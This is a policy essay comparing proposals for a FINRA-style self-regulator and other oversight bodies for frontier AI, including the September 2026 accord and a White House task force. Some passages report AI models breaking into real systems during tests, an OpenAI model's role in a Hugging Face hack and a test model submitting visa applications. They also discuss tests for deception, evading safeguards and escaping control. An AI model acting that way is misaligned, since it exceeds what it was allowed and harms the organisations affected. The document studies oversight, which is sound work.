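The US government has no general power to approve AI models before release, but it has still intervened. In early June 2026, President Trump issued an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, which led the company to disable them temporarily. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI made significant changes at the government's request before releasing its own new model. Both companies thought the government had overreacted.

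Outsiders could not tell what rules the government was applying. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent on September 9, urged Trump to publish the framework that supported his order. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the office with the most experience testing models. Its director resigned in July after about three months in the job. Kahn (2026) reported in *A FINRA for AI* that CAISI was believed to have lost influence in a struggle over which agencies should lead on AI. Even so, several proposals depend on its expertise.

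### Thomas's supervised regulator

In April 2026, Mark Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, proposed an SRO like FINRA for frontier AI. Congress would create a new supervising agency and require developers above a certain size to join the SRO. The agency would recognize the Frontier Model Forum as the SRO. In Thomas's example, a developer whose model scored above a set threshold on a test for biological risk would have to run further tests and reduce the danger before release. If it released the model anyway, the Forum could suspend and fine the developer.

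His second article, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), appeared on July 30 and changed much of the plan, which no longer built on the Forum. Instead of each member company having a seat on the board, as in the April version, the developers would elect a smaller group of industry governors, so that no single company could easily push through rules that suited it. Independent governors would outnumber them by two or three. A new independent governor would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independents, and the supervising agency could veto the appointment.

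Thomas also dropped the proposal for a new agency, because it would be hard to get through Congress and could take years to set up. Instead, CAISI's model-testing staff would become the core of a supervisor inside the Commerce Department. His April plan would have let minor rule changes take effect immediately, as they do at FINRA. The July plan requires the supervisor to approve every rule before it takes effect, which is safer under the private nondelegation doctrine.

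The supervisor would have FERC's power to order a rule on a given subject, with a deadline added, and the SEC's power to write the rule itself if the response was inadequate. Thomas expects this threat to keep the industry from writing only the minimum the statute requires.

Thomas described enforcement as the least developed part of the other proposals. In his plan, examiners would check how developers choose data, train models and monitor them after release. Models, including those a company uses only internally, would have to pass safety tests before deployment. Most disputes would end in an agreement to fix the problem. A developer could appeal a formal ruling to the SRO's board, then to the supervisor and then to a federal court. The supervisor could also act against a developer directly and would handle the most serious violations.

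The SRO would need engineers paid roughly $1 million a year each, by Thomas's estimate. In April he wanted developers to fund the SRO through fees. By July he preferred a charge on companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. The statute would set a minimum and a maximum for the charge. He argued that the charge would reduce any one developer's financial leverage and also raise money from foreign models running on American computers. Developers would also name safety officers, who might need a license from the SRO before they could sign off on tests.

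Thomas accepts that the full plan needs an act of Congress. He suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act in the meantime, which can protect companies from antitrust suits when they make voluntary agreements for national defense. Developers could then form a voluntary version of the body and send its guidelines to CAISI for approval. The government could limit its AI purchases to companies that followed the approved guidelines.

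### Google's plan and Hassabis's Standards Body

Google published its own version, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), on June 25. The paper calls for a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO), funded by the industry and subject to a government agency's veto. Its board would combine independent directors with industry representatives, but the paper doesn't specify the proportions. The supervising agency could be the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department, or another agency. Google lists FINRA, NERC and the American Medical Association among the organizations FARO could be modeled on, though the American Medical Association is a voluntary association that does not license doctors.

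Google would start with procedural audits. If a developer's framework promises to test every new model for help with cyberattacks, the auditor would check whether the developer ran the test, not whether the model is safe enough to release. Substantive audits, which examine the models themselves, would come later, once the FARO had adopted common standards. Developers could correct problems before the auditor finished its report, which would go to the FARO in confidence. *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026), Google's announcement of the plan, describes the audits as voluntary, but the white paper itself says developers could later have to submit models for substantive audits.

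Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made testing the priority in a personal essay published on July 14, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He proposed a US Standards Body modeled on FINRA. The body would set benchmarks, and any organization whose model scored high enough would count as a "Frontier Lab". These labs would initially share models voluntarily for up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market.

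The body would test whether models have dangerous knowledge and whether they try to deceive people or get around safeguards. The labs would help design the tests at first. Hassabis wanted the body to develop its own secret tests later, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to answer them without making it safer. He also thought the body could coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the risks became serious enough, which Google's paper did not propose.

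Hassabis told Axios he wanted the organization running "before year-end" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Kahn reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea and that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman called it thoughtful. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wanted a clearer timetable for making the tests compulsory. No such body had opened by early December.

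### The Bessent plan and the stalled order

Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). An independent regulator would vet AI models and report to the SEC. The plan would give Wall Street, which feared AI-assisted cyberattacks, and Silicon Valley a larger role in setting safety standards.

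Bloomberg's report on the plan, reprinted by Claims Journal, did not establish who would pay for the regulator, what tests it would run or what the SEC would do. Trump had not yet reviewed the plan. As Thomas pointed out, the SEC has long supervised private regulators but has no experience testing AI for biological or cyber risks.

Officials also circulated a draft executive order calling for an SRO for companies producing state-of-the-art models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The order had stalled by August.

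The table compares the four most developed designs. It uses Thomas's July version.

| Feature | Thomas | Google | Hassabis | Bessent plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for US developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations; the supervisor updates the test | Developers of frontier models, at first those above 10²⁶ operations | Labs whose models reach the body's benchmarks | Not reported |
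| Board | Small majority of independent governors; developers elect the rest | Independent and industry directors | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Not reported |
| Funding | Charge on sellers of computing power | Industry | Mostly industry | Not reported |
| Supervisor | New body in the Commerce Department, built from part of CAISI | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency | Federal government; no agency named | SEC |
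| Powers | Write binding rules, examine developers, test models and impose penalties | Set standards, verify safety practices and oversee audits | Test models before release, voluntarily at first; could coordinate a slowdown | Vet models; details not reported |
| Foreign models | Need certification before US cloud companies may offer them; foreign developers get no vote | Must meet US standards; approval in one country could count in others | Same tests as American models | Not reported |
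| Open-weight models | The supervisor keeps a register of tested models that companies may use | No separate treatment | Same tests as closed models | Not reported |

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, so Thomas would place the duty on the company that puts the model to use. That company could use only a model on the register, and would have to declare that it had not retrained the model to weaken its safeguards. The government would pay for the initial tests, because a foreign developer that gives its model away has little reason to pay for them.

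The proposals also differ over who decides which companies are covered. Thomas gives that decision to the government because existing developers could otherwise draw the boundary to their own advantage. Hassabis gives it to the Standards Body. Google would start with the number of operations, although it considers this a poor guide to risk. Either a government standards agency or the FARO would then replace that measure with a test of what a model can do.

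### Licensed private verifiers

Other designs would have several private bodies compete for developers' business. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called their version "regulatory markets" in a paper first published in 2019. The government would set a required outcome, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve it. Companies would have to buy supervision from a licensed regulator of their choice. Each regulator could develop its own methods, and the government would check the results and withdraw the license of any that failed.

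Competition could produce better ways of testing AI, and the government would not have to keep rewriting technical rules. But it would still need a way to measure the outcome. Thomas objected that the government's experts would have to run their own tests to check whether the auditors' results were valid, repeating much of the auditors' work.

In a related design, which Thomas calls "private governance", developers can choose to join a private body and receive protection from some lawsuits in return. If one member's safety failure causes the government to decertify the body, all its members lose that protection. Each developer would therefore have a reason to choose a body with strict standards and careful members.

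In 2025, California state senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 to put some of these ideas into law. The version that Thomas described in April 2026 would have created a state commission to set standards and license "independent verification organizations". Developers that chose to have one of these organizations verify their models would have gained some protection in court. Unlike FINRA's members, AI companies would have had no direct role in setting the standards. The bill was still pending in April. California's two-year legislative session ended on August 31, and any bill that had not passed by then lapsed.

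Stavros Gadinis (Gadinis, 2026, in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*) argued in September that AI companies already had internal safety systems but lacked independent standard-setting and auditing. He preferred these to a regulator under the White House's control.

### Bills for review by the government

Congress could also have officials, rather than a private body, review the models. Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a testing program in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part before releasing a model and, on request, hand over information such as its code and training data. A developer that broke the rules would owe at least $1 million a day.

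The sponsors chose a department that already does secret work on nuclear weapons and has powerful computers. Their bill answers the five questions simply, since officials would run the tests, taxpayers would pay, and no industry board would stand between the developer and the government. The department would need officials who could keep up with the companies, which is one reason Hassabis and Google prefer a body that can pay market salaries.

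Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had a draft called the Great American AI Act in early June. OpenAI published its own plan the same week, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. OpenAI wanted Congress to write state laws such as SB 53 into federal law, an approach it called "reverse federalism". In its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI argued that the world needed more than voluntary commitments and individual company policies. Anthropic also published a federal framework in June.

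By July, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all wanted outside tests before release and a body that could limit access to models it considered too dangerous, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026). They also wanted the United States to set the rules instead of leaving them to individual states or rival countries. But none of these bills had become law by the end of September, when Congress was at an impasse and Trump still opposed legislation, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

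### The accord of September 29

A series of security incidents created the immediate pressure for an agreement. In the best known, an OpenAI model was involved in a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On September 29, Trump met the heads of several AI companies at the White House and signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with six of them: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, which mainly makes the chips that developers use to train their models. Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

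Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists four layers in the accord: controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Each company promises "robust internal controls" over its models, which include monitoring what the models can do and giving staff enough authority to stop the models from hacking other systems. An "independent external auditor" will assess whether the controls work. A committee of the company's board will then read the internal and external auditors' reports.

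This closely resembles how large American companies have handled their financial accounts since Enron. They too have internal controls, an outside auditor and an audit committee on the board. But the accord names no equivalent of FASB or the PCAOB, so each company's auditor may have to decide what counts as an adequate control.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the White House announced no way to enforce it. The accord says it may make sense "over time" to turn its steps into laws and regulations. Duball reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters the accord was only a start. Companies were already doing some of what they promised or had previously committed to it, according to an Associated Press story in CP24's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The promise of outside audits is new for developers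 whose own frameworks did not already require them.

Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*) welcomed the accord as a path towards self-regulation but thought it left questions unanswered. Audit firms saw the accord as a source of work. EY, one of the four largest, published advice in November on how company boards should respond (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026, *What boards need to know about the White House Accord*).

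### The task force and its deadline

On October 4, Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. He supervised FINRA as chairman of the SEC from 2017 to 2020. Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, lead the group with him. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Bessent and Vice President JD Vance are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

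The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period, ending around February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes how the work is divided. Clayton and the national cyber director will run a working group on the September accord. Michael will build a system for developers to warn the government about hacks and other problems. The president's science advisers will report on cybersecurity, biological risks and control of AI models.

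The task force warned companies that it would not tolerate late notification or inadequate fixes, after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. But its first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, and it has concentrated on using existing law to make companies behave responsibly, according to Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*. Before the meeting, a news agency report in Deccan Chronicle, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), described avoiding excessive regulation as part of the task force's purpose.

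A private regulator is still possible. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reported that Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. The article covered recommendations from Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, so it is unclear whether the White House had adopted the idea or Nguyen was suggesting it.

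In November, governments also jointly affirmed in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) that no state, company or international organization could manage all the risks of frontier AI alone. The declaration is a diplomatic statement, so developers still face different rules in California and Europe, and the American accord remains voluntary.

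## Which lessons carry over to frontier AI safety rules?

The six companies that signed the September accord promised to hire outside auditors, but nobody has written the standards those auditors would apply. To see what the older bodies can teach about writing them, suppose a rule bars developers from releasing a model until someone has tested whether it helps people make biological weapons. Developers already run such tests on their own terms. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz 2026) reprints a reply in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a critic that the company had seen concerning results in these tests and had blocked possible attempts to use its models for bioweapons.

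### A bioweapons test under four designs

The most direct test is an uplift trial. Two groups of people with little biology training attempt the same tasks, using harmless substitutes for dangerous organisms. One group can use the model, and the other has only ordinary sources such as a search engine. The difference between the groups' success rates is the model's uplift. Whoever writes the rule has to decide how much uplift is too much, whether the model's safety filters stay on during the trial, and what a developer must do after a bad result.

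The table shows who would do each job if Congress or the industry copied one of the four main bodies.

| Step | FINRA design | FASB design | INPO design | ICANN design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | Staff of a compulsory industry body, with scientists on loan from developers | A full-time board whose members have left the industry | The body's staff and developers' experts | Groups of developers, cloud companies, scientists and users |
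| Approve | The body's board, then a government agency | The board alone, because an agency recognized it in advance | A board of developers' chief executives | The body's own board |
| Check | The body's examiners | An outside auditor checks the developer's own trial | Visiting experts, some from rival developers | The body's compliance staff |
| Enforce | Fines or suspension of the model, with appeals to the agency and the courts | A government agency and the courts | Pressure from other chief executives, then loss of membership | Loss of a contract the developer needs |
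| Likeliest failure | Lax examiners whom the agency does not notice | Auditors who depend on the developer, and lobbying of Congress | A developer hears the warning and releases the model anyway | Developers who can do without the contract |

Thomas sketched the FINRA version in April, and added that the supervising agency could sue to suspend a model if the self-regulator failed to act. But FINRA's process depends on publishing each proposal so that outsiders can object. A rule-maker could publish the limit on uplift but not the full test, because readers might learn something dangerous from the tasks, and a developer that knew the tasks could train its model to do badly on them. The agency would then be almost the only outsider able to judge whether the test was good.

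The FINRA process is also slow for frontier AI rules. The day-trading rule took effect almost nine months after FINRA's board voted for it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company changed its own threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons between its February and August reports. A private regulator could probably keep up only if the agency approved the limit on uplift and let the regulator's staff change the test questions without a new filing.

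The FASB design fits the September accord best, since the accord already provides for auditors and board committees. An independent board would decide, for example, how many people a trial needs and how a developer must report the results. But each developer would choose and pay its own auditor, as Enron did, so a second body like the PCAOB would have to inspect the auditors. A strict standard could delay a product by weeks, which costs more than a charge against reported profit, so developers would have at least as much reason to lobby Congress as technology companies had in the fight over stock options.

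INPO's method would be most useful after release. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August that a filter meant to catch chemical and biological misuse had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. A test before release would not have found that gap, but visiting experts who watched how staff maintained the filters might have. But INPO pressed Philadelphia Electric for more than two years before the NRC shut Peach Bottom, and an AI developer could release several models in that time. No federal agency has a clear general power to make the developer stop.

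The ICANN design needs an equivalent of the root zone, something that developers cannot do without and that one body controls. The closest equivalent is computing power. Cloud companies could agree to rent large amounts of it only to developers that had signed a contract with the testing body. This requirement would also reach foreign developers that use American computers. But several companies rent out computing power, and some, such as Google, train frontier models themselves. An agreement among them to turn customers away would also risk an antitrust suit.

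Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* describes ICANN as working under delegation from the US government. That arrangement ended in 2016, so an AI body modeled on today's ICANN would have no agency above it to notice a badly run test.

### Would one developer's accident hurt the others?

Utilities cooperated with INPO because they believed that an accident at any plant threatened every reactor. The events of 2026 suggest that AI developers share this kind of risk only in part. When the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to disable its newest models in June, competitors could keep selling theirs, although the White House soon put similar pressure on OpenAI, as Thomas noted. After the summer's security incidents, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety, according to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026).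 The government then sought promises from companies that had not caused the incidents. One company's failure therefore does affect the others, but so far only mildly, and a customer who loses access to one model can switch to another within a day, which customers of a regional electricity monopoly could not do.

A biological attack would probably bring much harsher restrictions on every AI developer. But investigators might never establish which model had helped the attackers, or whether any had. That uncertainty would spread the blame across the industry and give each developer less reason to prevent an attack. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety program, is a warning because its members seem to have done more to prevent accidents at their own plants than to reduce pollution that harmed their neighbors. A pandemic would be more like the pollution, since it would harm nearly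 everyone but leave the developer's data centers intact.

Competition from abroad weakens the incentive further. If Washington had closed American reactors after Three Mile Island, foreign utilities could not have taken over their customers, but Chinese AI companies could gain a great deal from a halt in the United States. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect and changes fast, and that people disagree about its risks. Hatz replies that a comparison can still be useful when the two cases differ, because it can show that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. Relying on companies' shared fate seems to be one such policy.

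A more modest part of INPO's work, passing warnings about incidents from one operator to others, may transfer well. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models broke into other organizations' real systems during tests. The same outside partner had built all the tests, and a mistake in the setup had connected the models to the internet. If that partner or one like it works for several developers, the other developers need to hear about the mistake quickly. The nuclear industry had the same sort of problem in 1977, when a valve stuck at Davis-Besse and no warning reached Three Mile Island.

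### Can a dozen competitors govern one another?

FINRA has about 3,200 member firms. Thomas estimates that an AI body would have perhaps a dozen, each with far more political influence than a typical broker. He accepts that this concentrates power and calls for strong independent governors and protection for whistleblowers. But he also sees an advantage, because a frontier developer cannot hide among twelve companies the way Bernard Madoff could among thousands of brokers.

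Thomas also expects members to want their rivals examined. Each rule burdens some developers more than others, so at least one company will usually benefit when the body enforces it. That is plausible for a single rule, but the same companies will deal with each other over many rules, and they could trade leniency on one for leniency on another. The Nasdaq market makers competed for customers every day and still kept to a pricing convention that cost those customers money. Small groups can generally keep up such an arrangement more easily, because each member can see what the others are doing.

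The small number of frontier developers also makes it harder for an AI body to be seen as legitimate. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, by Vinh Nguyen, attributes FINRA's legitimacy to its thousands of members and its independent board. Nguyen would add a second class of members to an AI body, including banks and hospitals that use the models, government laboratories and public-interest groups. They would advise on standards and could appeal to a government overseer if the developers ignored them. At ICANN, busy volunteers rarely challenged the board, which suggests that groups like these will need paid staff.

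Trade secrets are probably a greater obstacle than numbers. Utilities could send experts into one another's control rooms because they had little to hide. Anthropic was much more secretive when METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from frontier models, studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential details that rivals could use to speed up their own work.

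A company can reasonably want to protect that, so employees of rival developers could not inspect it. But rivals may accept a neutral inspector. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part, covering AI agents working inside their companies. The pilot was voluntary, so we can't tell from it how a developer would treat an inspector who could block a release.

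### What METR could and could not measure

INPO could compare nuclear plants by their emergency shutdowns and their workers' radiation doses, and an auditor can check a company's accounts against its bank balance. AI developers have no equally reliable way to measure misalignment risk, the risk that a model will act against its developer's wishes and cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic's August report rated this risk as low. METR assessed that rating in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of its safeguards and training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would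 detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This review was fairly light. It relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto it, though the company made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The review is still good evidence about measurement, because the reviewers found the method inadequate even though they agreed with Anthropic's answer. An inspector without an adequate method cannot give a developer a clear pass or fail.

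METR found similar problems in Anthropic's assessments of another risk, that AI might automate research fast enough to cause a catastrophe. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If a legal duty had depended on that threshold, Anthropic and METR would have disagreed about whether the duty applied.

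Tests also become less useful as models improve. By August, Anthropic's best tests of research ability were saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to tell them apart. Simple record-keeping is difficult too. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts for break-ins and found three incidents. It found a fourth after noticing, while assembling material for METR, that it had missed a set of transcripts. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Preparing for the outside review exposed the gap, so the review helped even before it began.

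Cotra concluded that talk of auditing and verifying is premature while companies do not make standardized claims that an auditor could check. Nguyen and colleagues likewise wrote that there is no settled science of assessing frontier models. But there was no settled way to measure profit either when the SEC began asking for "substantial authoritative support" in 1938, and private boards spent decades agreeing on one. A private body for frontier AI could likewise start by requiring developers to report their evidence in a common form. The analogy is limited, because a company that overstates its profits eventually runs out of cash, whereas a developer that underestimates the risk of a rare catastrophe may look right for years.

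Biological risk is easier to measure than misalignment, but even an uplift trial can mislead. Suppose 10 percent of people complete a key task without the model and 20 percent complete it with the model, so the model doubles their chances. With 50 people in each group, the standard error of the difference, a measure of how much chance alone moves it, is

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 50 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 50) ≈ 0.07

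or 7 percentage points. The real difference is only 10 points, so a conventional statistical test would miss it about seven times in ten. To catch it four times in five, the researchers would need roughly 200 people in each group.

A developer could therefore get a reassuring result just by running a small trial. A good rule would require the developer to show that uplift is below the limit, not just that a trial found no clear effect. Experts can write such a requirement now, though nobody can yet write a convincing pass mark for misalignment.

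### Judging the work and insuring the risk

In the economic model of self-regulation, the government's threat works only if the government can see how strict the private body is. For the bioweapons rule, the supervising agency would need to run some of the trials itself, much as the FAA kept doing some of Boeing's inspections. A Tech Policy Press article noted that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, depends on voluntary agreements with developers, and warned that enforcement would be weak if everyone able to audit AI systems worked for the companies. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the knowledge gap between companies and regulators is wider in AI than in finance and likely to grow.

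Federal pay rules are a bigger obstacle to hiring engineers than the total cost, because they do not allow salaries of about $1 million a year, the figure Thomas gives. At that salary, 100 engineers would cost $100 million a year, around 8 percent of FINRA's projected operating expenses for 2026.

In biology, the government may also know more than the developers about some of the dangers, because it has classified information about weapons and staff cleared to see it. Nguyen and colleagues expect a testing body to produce findings that are national security secrets, and to become a prime target for spies because it would hold unreleased models from every developer. The SEC, which supervises FINRA, has no experience with this kind of work, which is a good reason to give a FINRA-style body for AI a different supervisor.

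Insurance helped INPO because a poor evaluation could raise a utility's premiums. Thomas doubts that insurers could do much about catastrophic AI risk. He notes that private insurers provide only $500 million of liability cover for a nuclear plant, compared with $750 million to $2 billion for a single commercial aircraft. Developers may also discount the threat of lawsuits, because a catastrophe would bankrupt them anyway. Insurers eventually reduced losses from cyberattacks, but mostly by making companies adopt basic precautions, such as installing software updates on time.

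A shared pool like the one under the Price-Anderson Act would be small unless each developer promised much more than a nuclear operator does. At $158 million each, twelve developers would raise about $1.9 billion. To match the nuclear industry's pool of roughly $16 billion, each would have to promise about $1.3 billion. The largest companies could probably afford that, and it would give them a direct financial interest in one another's safety, but newcomers might not be able to afford it. Even the full pool would cover only a tiny part of the damage from a pandemic.

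### The case for a supervised self-regulator

Thomas argues that a developer that spends more time on safety releases its models later and may lose customers and investors. Compulsory rules remove that disadvantage because every developer must follow them, and a statute could exempt the necessary cooperation between developers from antitrust law. A private body could also pay for experts and adjust its rules faster than Congress. He answers the objection that companies would capture such a body by saying that they already influence AI policy through private lobbying, and that a self-regulator would at least move much of that influence into a public process.

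Thomas also argues that a private board with long, staggered terms may be the only part of the system that does not change with each election. *Trump v. Slaughter* strengthened this argument, because presidents can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies. Thomas adds that Congress has repeatedly given self-regulators high salaries, industry funding and faster procedures, but has never given all three to a direct regulator, although in theory it could.

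The argument about competition is convincing, but it supports compulsory rules of any kind, including rules that a government agency writes. The argument about speed is weaker now that Thomas wants the supervisor to approve every rule in advance. The board's independence is also limited, because the supervisor would approve its budget and could veto its governors, so a president could still put pressure on it. Congress could remove those controls, but that would weaken the body's defense under the private nondelegation doctrine.

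The PCAOB is the best counterexample to the claim that expertise requires a self-regulator. Congress funded it through compulsory fees and exempted it from federal pay scales, but gave audit firms no votes on its board. It therefore has most of what Thomas wants from a private body without letting the industry help govern it. Its recent budget cuts and the House's attempt to abolish it show the risk of close political control, though a self-regulator that annoyed the government could face the same treatment.

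### Drift into federal control

The Cato Institute raised a different objection, that a FINRA for AI would not stay private in any meaningful sense. In the 1930s, SEC chairman William O. Douglas said the government would keep a shotgun behind the door and hope never to use it. Congress gave the SEC much more control in 1975, and courts are now demanding more supervision of private enforcement. Cato argues that a loosely supervised private body can use public power without accountability, but that supervising it tightly brings back the delays self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

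Cato would therefore split the work among several private bodies, each under an agency that already knows the subject. A body for biological risks would answer to the Department of Health and Human Services, and one for cyberattacks to the federal cybersecurity agency. CAISI would decide which models are covered and set minimum tests. The private bodies could write test methods and conduct audits. An agency would make any decision to block a model or punish a developer, or would promptly review it before it took effect.

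This division suits the bioweapons rule. Private scientists could design the trial, and a health agency with relevant expertise could decide whether to block the model. It works less well for a model that tries to escape human control, because no existing agency has long experience with that danger. A general-purpose model would also need clearance from several bodies, which might disagree about the same safeguard. Cato wants evaluators to compete, but credit rating agencies also competed, and issuers could choose whichever gave the best grade. Cato recognizes this danger and relies on a federal minimum to contain it.

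The drift toward federal control is less alarming than Cato makes it sound. The exchanges had misused their freedom before Congress acted, and Cato accepts that some of the change was justified. More federal control is a failure only if it leads to worse rules or much slower rule-making.

Nguyen and colleagues propose splitting the funding as well as the tasks. Only money from outside the industry would pay for writing the definitions of "safe" and "tested", while developers would pay for shared testing equipment. They base this on the credit rating agencies, whose customers paid for their own ratings. The separation seems wise, but somebody has to supply the outside money every year, and the IASB's troubles show that voluntary contributors can be unreliable.

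### The case for rules set by government

Other critics think the industry should have at most a small role. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, accepts that self-regulators could do a narrow job but not that they could replace public oversight. He also worries about a system that locks in a few established companies at the public's expense. Thomas thinks this risk is modest because following the rules costs little compared with the billions needed to train a frontier model. That is a fair answer for newcomers that train their own frontier models, but a self-regulator could also write rules that burden open-weight models, which compete with its members' paid products.

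Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objected that the September accord leaves developers free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler 2026, *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*). He also wrote that "Power does not regulate itself" in an essay on the White House's earlier policy framework.

Twenty organizations, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and Consumer Reports, took this position to the Senate on September 16. They wanted the government, "not AI companies", to set binding safety standards. They also asked for mandatory independent audits and for states to keep the right to go further than federal law. They argued that developers had lost the public's trust by releasing harmful products and by not being fully open about incidents with unreleased models.

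The record of private rule-makers gives these critics considerable support. Responsible Care, for example, had no penalties and did little to reduce pollution. But government control does not guarantee strict rules, as the SEC's 1978 decision in favor of the oil companies showed. The coalition's demand also does not specify how much of the drafting a private body may do. If private experts propose a rule and an agency can reject or rewrite it, a court would say that the government made the decision, but the signatories might disagree.

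One useful way to divide the work is to separate value judgments from technical ones. *Regulatory Markets* argues that many of the choices in AI rules depend on values, which makes it hard to justify leaving them to standards organizations. In the bioweapons rule, how much uplift the public should tolerate is a value judgment, because a lower limit reduces the danger but also delays models that could help medical research. The number of people needed in a trial is mostly a statistical question. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* supports a similar division, with CAISI setting the acceptable risk and independent organizations testing the models. In practice the two kinds of judgment overlap. A test too weak to detect uplift in effect raises the limit, so the agency also has to approve the testing method.

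### What voluntary bodies could do first

Simpson and colleagues make the most careful case for starting with voluntary action. They found that industry groups had been key to improving safety in aviation and nuclear power, and they argue that similar groups in AI could draw on developers' expertise and resources without overburdening the companies. A voluntary body can also begin work while Congress is deadlocked. *Governing AI Without Agencies* expects self-regulation to be a main form of American AI governance in the near term, and identifies antitrust law as the main constraint on it. It suggests that the government could use its purchasing to reward good conduct.

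However, both industries that Simpson and colleagues chose had a strong public regulator. INPO could rely on the NRC to close a plant, and the FAA could ground an aircraft. Their work is therefore much better evidence for a voluntary body that works alongside a regulator than for one that replaces it. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) similarly concludes that the September accord would need binding enforcement or federal oversight to succeed. A voluntary body could still share incident reports and try out test methods, because neither depends on punishing anyone.

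### Sorting the features

The table sorts the main features of the older bodies by how well they suit frontier AI. "Changes" means the feature could work in a different form.

| Feature | Transfers? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agency can order a rule by a deadline and write it if the response is poor | Yes | Otherwise developers could write one easy rule and stop |
| Compulsory membership | Yes, for American developers | A careful developer can otherwise lose customers to a careless one |
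| Inspectors who do not depend on the company they inspect | Yes | Fear for pay or a career can silence an inspector in any industry |
| Prompt sharing of incident reports | Yes | Several developers can make the same mistake or use the same supplier |
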